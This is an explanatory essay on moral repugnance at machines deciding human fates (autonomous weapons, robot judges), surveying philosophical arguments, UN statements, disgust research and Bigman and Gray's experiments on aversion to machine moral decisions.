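# Moral disgust at robots deciding the fate of humans

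## The reaction and the questions it raises

Many people recoil from the idea that a machine should decide whether a human dies, goes to prison or stays locked in a room. Campaigners have used this reaction to argue for banning autonomous weapons, psychologists have run experiments to find out what causes it, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a response to a real wrong or only reflects how human minds work. People often call the reaction disgust, but disgust is a specific emotion of revulsion and withdrawal, and it may not be what they feel. The broader word repugnance covers any strong felt rejection of such decisions by machines, whatever the emotion behind it.

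Two cases isolate the reaction. In the first, an army commander sees an enemy artillery vehicle on a video feed of an empty stretch of desert, checks that no civilians are near, and orders a strike that kills the three soldiers inside. In the second, an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it, is patrolling the same desert. It detects the same vehicle and fires the same munition, killing the same three soldiers. The target is lawful in both cases, and nobody else is hurt. Many people find the commander's strike grim but acceptable and the weapon's strike abhorrent.

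Since the two strikes have the same result, the common objection that robots will hit the wrong people cannot explain the difference. The assumption of equal accuracy is more realistic than it sounds. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) accepts that machines may come to tell military from civilian targets very reliably, perhaps better than people do, when the targets are ships, tanks or aircraft in a bounded area. He doubts that they will do so when the targets are infantry and insurgents in a city. He thinks the widespread sense that something is wrong with robots killing people persists even where the targeting is good, and he looks for what could justify it.

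Someone who objects to the second strike even on these terms holds principled opposition, which does not depend on how well the machine performs. Outcome-dependent opposition would weaken if the machine produced better results. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measures principled opposition by whether people agree that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. The two kinds are hard to distinguish in practice, because a person who hears that the weapon is as accurate as the commander may not believe it.

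In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) describes a gunner who fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions. The shell might kill any soldier nearby, or none, and nobody may ever know why it killed one man and spared the next. If autonomous weapons horrify people because no person picks the victim, the gunner's shell should horrify them too, but mostly it does not. Perhaps people have grown used to something they should abhor, or perhaps they think it is worse for a machine to pick the victim than for nobody to do so.

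### Killing, punishing and restraining

Deciding a person's fate means determining whether they die, are punished or lose their freedom by force. A program that rejects a loan application doesn't decide someone's fate in this sense, though it can ruin a year of their life. Killing, punishing and restraining should be considered separately, because a good objection to a machine doing one of them may not apply to the others.

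Killing is irreversible, and in war the victim need not have done anything wrong, because soldiers are lawful targets by virtue of being soldiers. Punishment imposes a harm in response to an offence, so it needs a finding of guilt, and it expresses blame. Restraint covers arrest, detention before trial and compelled medical care. It stops people from doing something or going somewhere, often without any claim that they deserve it, and the authorities can usually lift it later. If the trouble with a robot judge is that a machine cannot blame anyone, that would be a serious objection to letting machines sentence people, but it would not apply to a machine that locks a ward door to keep a delirious patient out of traffic.

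The disgust extends beyond weapons, however. Half a century ago, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote of his disgust at the idea of computer judges.

### How much the machine decides

Machines can take a small or a large part in any of these decisions. For weapons, Sparrow describes a spectrum. At one end is the antipersonnel mine, which "decides" when to explode using a pressure sensor. At the other end are human beings and a theoretical artificial intelligence of human ability. Sparrow observes that there is little to argue about at either end. If autonomous weapons are only elaborate landmines, it is hard to see why they are controversial, and if they need the capacities of a human being, engineers in 2016 were a long way from building them.

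Sparrow's working definition covers the machines in between. He counts a weapon as autonomous if it can identify possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight, and if it is complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what or whom it will attack and why. The uncertainty condition is meant to exclude merely automatic systems such as the Phalanx, a gun that ships carry to shoot down incoming missiles. The Phalanx arguably counts as autonomous under the more common definition, which requires only that a weapon select and attack targets without further human intervention.

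In *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use*, Reichberg and Syse (2024) distinguish machines that collect data and recommend targets from machines to which people delegate the decision itself. Leveringhaus sets out the standard terms for where the human stands in relation to the decision "loop" of a weapon. With a person in the loop, an operator makes each decision to apply force in real time. With a person on the loop, the operator stands by and can override the weapon. An out-of-the-loop weapon has no operator once it is under way. Courts face a similar range of choices. A score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend can inform a judge, or it could in principle determine the sentence.

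Labels such as "in the loop" can mislead. A tired analyst who approves every entry on a list of recommended targets is formally in the loop, though the software did nearly all the choosing. Leveringhaus grants that an operator's real ability to override a weapon may be very small. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control but not endorsed by it, the physicist Mark Gubrud notes that people supervising air-defence systems have often failed to abort an attack, with deadly results.

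A weapon with nobody in the loop still depends on human decisions. Leveringhaus distinguishes the programmer's macro-choice to attack enemy combatants from the machine's micro-choice of one combatant over another. In the desert case, a human decided that enemy artillery crews should die, and the machine chose these three men at this moment.

People seem to be disgusted by machines that initiate violence, but hardly at all by machines that restrain it. Gubrud also imagines a homing missile that calls off its attack when it detects people near the target, and then destroys itself safely or steers for open ground. This missile would in effect be deciding whether to kill, yet it is hard to imagine anyone finding it repugnant. The case counts against the simplest account of the reaction, that people recoil whenever a machine decides whether somebody lives.

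Weapons toward the far end of the spectrum are no longer hypothetical. According to Semafor's *UN secretary general seeks ban on AI weapons* (2026), Ukraine reportedly killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024.

### Repugnance as an argument

Two years before Gubrud wrote his essay for ICRAC, he proposed to the group that the dictum "machines shall not decide to kill" could form the core of a treaty. He recalled that almost everyone who considered the idea of machines making that decision found it abhorrent, and he thought this "almost universal repugnance" could become the "engine" of a global movement to stop killer robots. He expected a minority to resist by arguing that such weapons were inevitable and militarily necessary.

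The law of armed conflict requires armies to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military gain. Gubrud doubts that either requirement implies a categorical ban. Humans misjudge targets too, and a commander may reasonably take some risk of a mistake. A robot that can recognise armed men may well spare more bystanders than a 500-pound bomb dropped on their building. If error were the central worry, he argues, the sensible response would be regulation and a slow rollout until the technology was good enough.

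So he called for a new principle of human control, and he acknowledges that nobody claimed to prove it from law, philosophy or science. His version extends well beyond killing. People would have a right not to suffer violent force or pain on a machine's decision, and not to live under a machine's threats of force, which would cover much punishment and restraint. He allows an exception for guns that shoot down incoming munitions to defend human lives, under continuous human supervision.

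Moral disgust can motivate people to oppose killer robots, but it does not show that they are right. Gubrud also gives reasons for opposing them. He fears an arms race, and wars that machines carry on when human beings would have said "Enough". In *Stopping killer robots*, Gubrud (2014) therefore advised opponents to point to the threat to global peace as well as the offence against humanity and public conscience.

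The phrase "public conscience" comes from the Martens Clause, a provision of the Hague Conventions on the laws of war. Under the clause, people in situations that no treaty covers remain protected by "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons would violate both standards and that states should therefore ban them in advance. The political scientist Charli Carpenter explained on the blog Duck of Minerva that the clause helps opponents because, if enough people find the weapons shocking, that shock becomes a legal consideration, whatever the utilitarian arguments for the weapons. In a first rough sorting of written comments from 500 Americans, she found an "ugh" factor among many opponents. She found that "human nationalism", her term for the belief that certain acts belong in human hands "whether rational or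 not", was even more prominent.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has used the same language with diplomats for years. In 2019 he told a group of government experts that machines able to kill without human involvement were politically unacceptable and morally repugnant, according to the United Nations' *Machines Capable of Taking Lives without Human Involvement Are Unacceptable*. He went further in July 2026, when he opened a meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* records that he called the weapons killer robots, repeated that they were morally repugnant and demanded a ban under international law. He said that in justice, healthcare and policing, too, "machines can inform, but humans must decide". Governments have moved more slowly. Talks in Geneva the same year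 ended with a plan to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports.

Leveringhaus wrote his chapter in response to the 2019 statement. He objects that the law should not necessarily ban everything that is morally repugnant, and that it is unclear what is supposed to make these weapons repugnant. He suspects that such statements rely on a "Yuck" factor, which he calls a notoriously unreliable guide to ethics, since people can find harmless things revolting and stay calm about things that are seriously wrong. The objection is fair against anyone who offers only the feeling. But we cannot infer how reliable this particular reaction is from the unreliability of revulsion in general, and a short message to diplomats could not be expected to contain a theory of what is wrong with killing by machine.

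The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* notes that military robots strike many people as "terrifying and morally odious." It considers whether people react this way because there may be nobody it would be right to punish when such a robot does harm. If so, they have a reason for their reaction, even if few of them could state it.

### Cause, evidence and policy

Disputes about the reaction tend to treat three separate questions as one. What causes it? Is it evidence that letting machines decide people's fate is wrong? And what should governments, armies and courts do about it either way?

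Psychologists can investigate the causal question by experiment, but answering it does not automatically settle the others. In nine experiments with more than 2,400 participants, described for the Oxford Martin School, psychologists studied how people regard someone who would sacrifice one person to save several. Participants trusted those who refused on principle more than those who weighed up the consequences, and gave the refusers more money in an economic game. But they trusted people who endorsed the sacrifice and said they found the decision difficult as much as the refusers. The psychologists suggest that this helps explain distrust of machines, which reach moral decisions by calculation and feel no such difficulty. People might then distrust a machine even when its judgments are ideal, and the psychologists wonder whether the problem lies in human psychology rather than in the robots.

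The experiments were about trust in other people, so applying their results to robots is conjecture. Even if the conjecture is correct, it doesn't settle whether the distrust is sensible. Hesitation before a killing may be a decent sign that someone takes life seriously and will stop if the situation changes, in which case people who are troubled by its absence in a machine have noticed a real problem. Or the preference for hesitant people may be a good rule for choosing friends that doesn't work for targeting software.

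The repugnance can be both rational and a feature of human psychology, because every moral judgment has psychological causes, including the correct ones. Horror at torture depends on a capacity to imagine another person's pain, and nobody treats that fact as a defence of torture. The opposing judgment, that machines should decide whenever they would save more lives, has psychological causes too. The repugnance carries some weight if it responds to something that bears on right and wrong, such as the fact that nobody will answer for a death. But if people recoil because the robot reminds them of a monster in a film, they would feel the same whether or not it was wrong to let robots decide, so their reaction is not evidence either way.

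Whether the reaction is evidence of a real wrong does not by itself settle policy either. Leveringhaus denies that autonomous weapons are morally repugnant, but he thinks deploying them would be reckless in all but a few cases, because they are unpredictable and people may be unable to regain control of them. Sparrow finds the theoretical basis of the intuition weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a prohibition. A government might also conclude that the reaction reflects a real wrong and decline to legislate, as governments do with most lies and broken promises. Even if the reaction reflects no wrong, officials must deal with its effects if soldiers refuse to serve beside the machine or a prisoner will not accept a sentence as justice because no person passed it.

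## Disgust, fear, anger and distrust

A person who recoils from a machine that decides to kill may feel disgusted, afraid, angry, unnerved or merely distrustful, and may not know which. The difference matters in practice because an engineer can address fear by proving that the machine is safe, and an army can address anger by holding someone responsible. Disgust is harder to address, and sceptics find it the easiest to dismiss.

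### Two theories of disgust

Disgust often comes with nausea. Psychologists broadly agree that bodily fluids and waste, decay, filth, rats, insects and some sexual acts trigger it. They disagree about its origin, and *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) describes the two leading theories.

The first theory is that disgust evolved to keep people away from infection. Signs of probable disease trigger it, and so does the thought of them, which is how the theory explains disgust at acts that infect nobody. Necrophilia, for example, brings to mind contact with a diseased corpse. Valerie Curtis, a hygiene researcher in London, extends the theory to morality. According to Nautilus' *Misdeeds & Disease* (2013), she thinks people developed manners so they could mix without contaminating one another, and that they now find social "parasites" disgusting much as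 they do real ones.

The psychologist Paul Rozin instead traces disgust to the rejection of bad tastes. A bitter taste can indicate poison, and newborn babies gape to expel it. He argues that this response later came to protect people from contamination more generally, and from reminders that humans are animals that excrete, copulate and die. Each culture then extends the response to people and acts it considers immoral. Contamination in Rozin's sense doesn't require germs. Adults in his experiments refused to eat chocolate shaped like dog faeces. *Is Moral Disgust Good or Bad?* (Sirgiovanni, 2020) notes that well-educated participants also refused to wear Hitler's sweater, as if his vices could pass to them through it.

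Neither theory gives an obvious reason to feel disgust at a sentencing program running on a server. The program carries no disease, has no smell, and reminds people of their animal nature less than a human judge does. The autonomous weapon in the desert leaves three corpses, but the commander's strike does too, so the corpses would not explain greater disgust at the weapon.

Disgust at the thought of wearing Hitler's sweater is a closer match. People might feel that killing taints the weapon, or that the people who wrote the software have passed something on to it. But this wouldn't explain disgust at a robot choosing who dies, because a rifle used in a massacre, which doesn't choose anybody, should then repel them just as much.

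Leveringhaus suspects that a "yuck factor" lies behind talk of morally repugnant weapons. The term comes from bioethics, where it means revulsion at new technologies such as cloning and genetically modified food. These technologies mostly involve eating something or altering a living body. Sirgiovanni cites European polls in which growing familiarity seemed not to reduce unease about cloned or modified food, compared with nanotechnology. If that revulsion persists because it concerns food and bodies, repugnance at a machine judge should fade as people get used to it, and if it doesn't, the yuck factor is probably the wrong explanation.

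Both theories allow for real disgust in one case, where someone first judges that it is wrong for a machine to decide who dies and then feels disgust at it, as they would at other wrongs. The disgust is then a result of the objection, not its source.

One experiment compared reactions to people and machines using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and a second player accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Landy and Goodwin report that participants who had seen disgusting pictures rejected unfair offers more often when they believed a person had made the offer, but not when they believed a computer program had. This is a slight hint that people direct disgust more readily at human wrongdoers than at machines. However, the experiment did not involve killing, the stakes were small, and the disgust came from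 the pictures rather than from anything the computer did.

### "Disgusting" as a word for "wrong"

The main evidence that people are disgusted by machines that kill is that they say so. But people also use "disgusting" as a general word for "very wrong". In *Repugnance as Performance Error*, the philosopher Joshua May (2016) cites the novelist Philip Pullman, who used the word for a policy that stopped people from sending books to prisoners. The policy presumably did not make him feel sick. May thinks that such uses are often metaphors, or a way to say that something is especially heinous.

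In everyday English, people often use "disgust" to mean anger too, so a survey that asks whether people find killer robots disgusting will count people who are angry as well as those who feel sick. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by studying facial expressions. A team at the University of Toronto found that people who had been cheated in a game raised their upper lips, as people do when they taste something bitter. But anger also raises the lip, as Nautilus notes, and other critics argue that people make the face deliberately to signal disapproval.

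Landy and Goodwin describe a study in which participants who had read about a moral violation were more likely than others to choose a cleaning product as a gift to take home, which suggests that they wanted to wash themselves. Even so, *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* finds that researchers agree on little beyond the fact that people use the language of disgust about some moral violations and sometimes feel disgust.

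Joseph Weizenbaum's "disgust" at computer judges could therefore have been either revulsion or indignation expressed in strong language.

### What would make the reaction go away?

A better way to identify the emotion is to ask what would remove it.

Sirgiovanni notes that disgust deals with microscopic threats and that larger ones tend to cause fear. An armed robot is a large threat, and people may fear that it will malfunction and fire on an ambulance, or that an enemy will take control of it. Years of successful trials and a reliable off switch should calm these fears. Anyone who believes that the weapon works and still recoils at the desert strike has some reason other than fear of malfunction.

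Angry people need somebody to blame, and the general who deployed a machine or the minister who bought it is a better target than the machine itself. In *The Technology of Outrage*, Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) ask why arguments about biased algorithms become so heated. They suspect it is because software is being used in roles that normally belong to moral agents, such as sentencing criminals. Software in other roles, such as cruise control, does not provoke the same outrage. A program feels no guilt after a bad decision, and the people who run it can avoid guilt by shifting the moral burden onto the program. Bridewell and colleagues write that it "seems like cheating" to hand over a morally weighty decision in this way.

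A separate grievance is on behalf of the people the decision affects. When a computer refuses a loan and the loan officer says nothing can be done, the applicant has nobody to appeal to. A prisoner sentenced by a program would have the same complaint, with far more at stake.

All this is conjecture for which Bridewell and colleagues offer no data, but it yields a clear prediction. If people are angry at whoever delegated the decision, the reaction should weaken once someone has been held responsible, or once a person with real authority hears appeals. Neither would resolve one of their complaints, that it is dehumanizing for a machine to tell a person what they are worth, because the machine would still have done so.

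Eeriness is the unease people feel at a machine that looks almost human, so putting the same software in a plain metal box should remove it. Eeriness is a weak explanation for the reaction as a whole, because people also object to sentencing programs that have no appearance at all, and the weapon in the desert could look like an ordinary truck.

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human over machine judgment even where the machine performs as well or better. It doesn't have to involve strong feeling, since someone can calmly prefer a human weather forecaster. If people have this preference because they underestimate the machine, it should disappear once they see and believe a record of the machine's accuracy. Algorithm aversion should also apply to every kind of machine judgment, so a person who trusts software to forecast storms and read X-rays, but is horrified when it picks a target,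 objects to this use of algorithms in particular.

These emotions can also occur together. A soldier's mother might be afraid of the weapon and furious with the ministry, and proof that the weapon is safe would then remove her fear but not her anger.

### Anger changes with the circumstances

It is harder to say what would remove disgust. *The Negative Side of Disgust*, by the psychologists Giner-Sorolla and Harris, summarises experiments that Giner-Sorolla ran with Pascale Russell. In one, people reacted to a moral violation, such as kicking a dog, or eating a dog that a car had killed. They then considered mitigating circumstances and reacted again. Their anger changed, but their disgust did not.

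In another experiment, participants read about a character who, for instance, ate meat cloned from their own body or served cloned meat to guests without telling them. Some read that the character did this intentionally, and others that it was an accident caused by somebody else's error. People who feel angry about an act usually feel some disgust too, so Russell and Giner-Sorolla separated the two statistically. Anger differed between the intentional acts and the accidents when disgust was held constant, but disgust did not differ when anger was held constant.

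Researchers could run the same test on the desert strike. Participants would read that an autonomous weapon killed the three soldiers, and would rate their anger and disgust separately. Some would then learn that the army had meant the weapon to wait for an operator's approval, but a contractor had switched this off by mistake. Others would learn that the army's radio link had failed while the enemy artillery was about to shell a town. Both facts should reduce the reaction if it is anger at whoever delegated the decision, but should make little difference if it is disgust. A third group would read about the commander's strike, to show how much of the reaction is to the three deaths themselves.

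However, an unchanged reaction would not prove disgust, because principled opposition would also stay the same regardless of accidents and emergencies. The test therefore needs another measure, and the experiments suggest two.

The first is whether people can explain their reaction. Russell and Giner-Sorolla asked participants to explain their disgust or anger towards sexually stigmatised groups. Participants found it harder to give reasons for disgust than for anger, and tended to restate their judgement instead ("because they're evil"). People who oppose autonomous weapons on principle can usually give a reason, for example that nobody will be held responsible for a death.

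The second measure is what people want to do. Anger makes people confront whoever caused it, while disgust makes them avoid what disgusts them and wash. An angry participant would want an inquiry, but a disgusted one would refuse to touch the weapon or to work in the building where the army stores it. By this measure the public campaign against killer robots looks more like anger, since campaigners seek out diplomats and demand treaties. But campaigners are unusual people, and those who feel only disgust at the machines may not have joined.

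The results may also not apply to machines. Several of the acts in these experiments involved meat or dead animals, which disgust people before any moral question comes up. Disgust at a machine's decision would have no such physical source and might be more flexible.

### Whether disgust causes the judgment

Even if people feel disgust at the machine, the disgust might play no part in their opposition to it. Landy and Goodwin distinguish three hypotheses: judging an act wrong causes disgust, disgust makes an existing judgment harsher, or disgust is enough to make people condemn an act they would otherwise think neutral. The claim that people oppose machine killing only because it disgusts them requires something like the third.

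Psychologists have tested the second and third hypotheses with incidental disgust, which is disgust from a source unrelated to the act being judged. They have released foul smells, seated participants at filthy desks and shown them the toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*. In the earliest published study, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, such as "often", and then put the word in stories about wrongdoing. The participants judged the wrongdoing more harshly when the story contained the word.

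Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 experiments of this kind. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between the disgusted group's average and the control group's, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Across all the studies, *d* was 0.11, which means disgust explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's moral judgments. The effect was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that studies that found no effect were less likely to be published. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.01.

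They regard 0.11 as an upper bound, because seating people at a greasy desk may also annoy them, and the annoyance could make them harsher. An experiment by Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, supports the suspicion that disgust has no special effect on moral judgment. Some participants put a hand in imitation vomit and others in ice water, and the ice water group made the most severe judgments.

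Landy and Goodwin found a *d* of 0.21 for neutral acts, which matter most for the third hypothesis. This estimate came from only 13 studies, and the unpublished ones again showed no reliable effect.

Tastes and smells seemed to affect moral judgment more than other ways of inducing disgust, largely because of studies like one from 2011, in which 57 people drank something bitter, something sweet or water before judging six stories. The bitter drink made judgments much harsher, with a *d* of 1.09 against water and 1.22 against the sweet drink. In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,137 participants in 11 studies. The pooled effects were smaller than the original ones, some were in the opposite direction, and none was distinguishable from zero. A separate analysis did find harsher judgments after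 the bitter drink than after water, but it didn't find them harsher than after the sweet drink, which is hard to explain if disgust was responsible.

Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025) reached a different conclusion in a newer meta-analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*. They pooled 101 studies and found that disgust made moral judgments more severe by 0.40, on a measure almost identical to *d*. But they used only peer-reviewed publications, which is a serious weakness because unpublished studies tend to find no effect. They also included studies that only correlated people's general proneness to disgust with the severity of their moral judgments. In the studies that induced disgust, the effect was 0.30.

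Proneness to disgust correlates with moral judgment, but the correlation is hard to interpret. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, put it at 0.23, using data from more than 72,000 people. *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2019) argues that people who are sensitive to many kinds of feeling, not only disgust, make extreme judgments about many things besides morals.

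Salvo and colleagues are more useful on the reverse question. They found that wrongdoing does cause disgust, with an effect of 0.55. The effect appeared to be stronger for breaches of moral rules than for failures to help others, though the difference was borderline until they removed outlying studies. One of their examples of a moral rule is "do not play God", which forbids making ultimate decisions about another person's life or death. If people think a machine that selects its victims breaks this rule, or that its builder does, they might well feel disgust in the strict sense. This is probably the best argument for believing people who say such machines disgust them, though Salvo and colleagues did not study machines.

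May concludes from the experiments that disgust is psychologically almost irrelevant to moral judgment. He is responding to bioethicists such as Leon Kass, who treat repugnance at human cloning as a source of wisdom. May argues that incidental disgust changes how severely people judge an act, but not whether they judge it wrong. In one comparison from the hypnosis study, the average wrongness rating of an innocent act was 2.7 out of 100 without the trigger word and 14 with it. The difference was statistically significant, but on average both groups still judged the act not wrong.

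Intention affects moral judgments much more than disgust does. In an experiment May describes, a welder burns her partner's hand, and average ratings went from near the bottom of the scale to near the top depending on whether she knew this would happen and wanted it to. He therefore compares disgust to fatigue. A tired speaker who says "you did good" may still know the grammar, and someone who judges a little more harshly in a smelly room has not revealed anything about their moral understanding. If disgust usually results from a moral belief, it shows only that a person holds the belief, not that the belief is true.

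May's argument has a gap when applied to machines. Nearly all the experiments used disgust from an irrelevant source, such as a bad smell, but a person who recoils from an autonomous weapon is reacting to the weapon. Revulsion at the act itself could still affect moral judgment, even if a bad smell hardly does.

Landy and Goodwin describe a more relevant study, in which participants considered dilemmas where someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. Participants' beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their answers better than whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy. So even disgust at the act itself seems to influence people's judgments less than their beliefs about the act, at least when someone could be killed or injured.

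Repugnance is a safer word than disgust for this reaction. Calling it disgust in the strict sense should require evidence of nausea, avoidance or a wish to wash, and evidence that the feeling persists when the person learns that nobody intended the machine to decide. Charli Carpenter found "ugh" in Americans' written comments, but this is not enough, because people also write "ugh" when they are angry.

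## Experiments on moral decisions by machines

Researchers usually study what provokes this reaction by describing a decision to two groups of people, telling one group that a person made it and the other that a machine did, and comparing their answers. In 2018 the psychologists Bigman and Gray reported nine studies, most of which use this method, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. They recruited participants in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and typically paid them 30 cents each.

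### The same decision by a person and by a machine

In most of the studies, participants rated three statements from 1 to 5: that it is appropriate for the person or machine to make such decisions, that it "should be the one" to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them. Bigman and Gray reversed the third rating and averaged the three into a permissibility score. The table shows the average scores from the first six studies. The last column gives the size of the gap as *d*, worked out from the published figures. (For Study 4 the paper prints a slightly larger value, 1.26.)

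| Study | Decision | People recruited | Human | Machine | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-and-death choices while driving | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.6 |
| 2 | Parole | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.6 |
| 3 | Risky surgery, the child dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Drone strike, four children die | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.2 |
| 5 | Drone strike, failed or successful | 485 | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.5 |
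| 6 | Risky surgery, the child recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.6 |

In Study 1, participants read only that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that either a human driver or a computer program would make those decisions in a new car. They learned nothing about how well the program drove, so they may simply have expected it to drive worse than a human.

The parole study compared a committee of experts and community representatives with CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use. Participants read that parole depends partly on the prisoner's remorse and the emotional testimony of victims. A participant who doubted that a supercomputer can recognise remorse would have had an ordinary reason to prefer the committee, whatever they felt about machines in general.

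The next two studies held the decision and its result constant. In Study 3, a car has hit a child called Jason, and nobody can reach his parents. Surgery could save him from permanent paralysis, but it has a 5% chance of killing him. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason dies. In Study 4, a drone over Baghdad spots a man who looks like a known terrorist in a crowded suburb. Either Colonel Jones or CompNet decides to fire a missile, which misses the terrorist and kills four children on their way to school.

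Participants in both studies read that the human had a great capacity for compassion and that the computer was "totally lacking" in it, which could lead them to favor the human. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated the drone study with 243 new participants and left these descriptions out. The colonel scored 2.77 and the computer 1.65, a gap only slightly smaller than before.

Study 5 added a scenario in which the strike succeeds, killing the terrorist and causing minor injuries to a few bystanders. Success raised the average score across both deciders from 2.37 to 3.08, but the gap between colonel and computer did not change reliably. In Study 6, Jason's operation succeeds and he regains control of his body, but participants still preferred the doctor.

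Bigman and Gray take this to show that people are not averse only because they expect machines to decide badly. But participants were rating whether the computer should make decisions of this kind, and one good result is weak evidence about the next decision. A person could be glad that Jason recovered and still think that HealthComp was not competent to take the risk. Such opposition would be outcome-dependent, since a longer record of success might overcome it.

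The scores also measure something milder than repugnance. Someone who disagrees that the computer "should be the one" to decide may only think a doctor would be better, and none of the three statements is about a feeling. The computer scored 2.71 when the surgery succeeded, not far below the neutral midpoint of 3, but below 2 on parole and on drone strikes. The scenarios differ too much for a strict comparison, but people seem to resist a machine more when it decides to kill someone or keep them in prison than when it decides to treat them.

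### Perceived lack of mind

Bigman and Gray's explanation is mind perception, the degree to which people credit something with agency (thinking and planning) and experience (feeling). They asked participants to what extent the human or machine could do things such as plan, communicate, and feel pain or fear. In Study 5, the colonel scored 3.99 out of 5 for agency and 3.30 for experience, while CompNet scored 2.50 and 1.10. So participants thought the computer could think a little and feel almost nothing.

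Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis to test whether differences in perceived mind account for the gap in permissibility. They measured how much less mind participants saw in the machine than in the human, then estimated how strongly mind ratings predicted permissibility among people who read about the same decider. Multiplying the two gives the part of the gap that is statistically attributable to mind perception.

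In Study 4, the colonel scored 1.28 points more than the computer. Agency accounted for about 0.20 of this gap and experience for 0.86, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. The shares were very different in the parole study, where agency accounted for about 0.78 of the 1.62 points and experience for only 0.18, while 0.64 remained unexplained. In Study 6, where the surgery succeeds, experience had no reliable effect.

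These results fit the claim that people object to machines because machines lack minds, but do not prove it. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned participants to read about a machine, but could not randomly assign who saw a mind in it. A person who dislikes the idea of a computer ordering missile strikes may rate its mind lower for that reason. This could have happened in the surgery and drone studies, where participants rated permissibility before mind. A general distrust of computers could also lower both ratings.

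Ratings of CompNet's capacity for feeling also varied little in Study 5, with almost everyone giving it the lowest possible rating for experience, or close to it. The estimated link between experience and permissibility therefore comes mostly from people who read about the colonel. Those who thought him more capable of feeling were readier to let him decide, and the analysis assumes that the same holds for computers. Machines differ from people in other ways too. For example, nobody can put CompNet on trial, and an analysis that doesn't measure this difference may attribute its effect to mind.

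Bigman and Gray have better evidence from an extra experiment with 485 participants and no machine. Each participant got a randomly assigned description of Colonel Jones as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. High agency raised his permissibility score from 2.71 to 3.27, and high experience raised it from 2.76 to 3.24. So perceived mind does affect who people think may order a strike, at least when the candidates are human. But even the colonel with low agency scored well above CompNet's 1.90 in Study 5. Either no description can make a colonel seem as mindless as a computer, or people also object to the computer for some other reason.

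### Three attempts to reduce the aversion

The last three studies used Jason's operation. In Study 7, 100 people chose who should decide whether to operate. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones, and 64 chose Dr Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp. So most people were happy for a machine to take part as long as a doctor made the final decision. The study did not offer the option of letting the computer decide with a doctor able to stop it, which is closer to how an army would supervise an autonomous weapon.

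In Study 8, Bigman and Gray tried to make the machine seem more capable of feeling. Some participants heard HealthComp say in a flat computer voice that it had no emotions, and others heard it claim emotions in an expressive voice. The expressive version raised its experience rating from 1.14 to 1.95, but its permissibility score rose only from 2.29 to 2.43. The mediation analysis suggested that seeming more able to feel made the computer more acceptable, but that something else offset this effect. Bigman and Gray suspect that participants found a machine that seems to feel eerie. A simpler explanation is that most participants didn't believe its claim to have emotions, since 1.95 is still a low rating.

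Study 9 concerned expertise, and its result depended on how the researchers asked the question. In one version, 201 people chose between Dr Jones and HealthComp. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% chose the computer, though more than a quarter still chose the doctor, who was five times as likely to fail. Much of the opposition therefore depended on outcomes, and it weakened when people could compare the two records side by side.

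In the other version, each participant read about either the doctor or the computer, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%, and rated permissibility as before. The doctor scored 2.94 and the computer 2.49, and a higher success rate made no reliable difference. Bigman and Gray take this as a sign that the aversion is tenacious, and point out that the average doctor scored higher than the expert computer, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. But the expert doctor scored no better than the average one. If participants ignored the success rate even for a human doctor, the result is weak evidence of stubbornness towards machines in particular.

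The gap between doctor and computer was also small in this version, at about 3% of the variation in scores. (The paper prints an effect size of 0.34, but its own test statistic implies 0.034, which suggests a misplaced decimal point.)

### Acting, refraining and looking human

Bigman and Gray's participants judged machines that had acted. Judgments differ when a machine could act but doesn't. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues asked people about a repairman or a repair robot who could divert a runaway train so that it would kill one miner instead of four. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to make the sacrifice. They blamed the robot more for doing nothing, and the man more for acting.

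A person who blames the robot for leaving the switch alone thinks it should have chosen the victim, which fits poorly with the view that people simply don't want machines to decide who dies. Such blame also complicates the conjecture, described for the Oxford Martin School, that people distrust machines for the same reason they distrust humans who calculate about lives. People may hold a robot to a different standard and expect it to calculate. That doesn't mean they like having a robot control the switch. In the scenario the train was already out of control, and nobody asked participants whether the mine should have given a robot this job.

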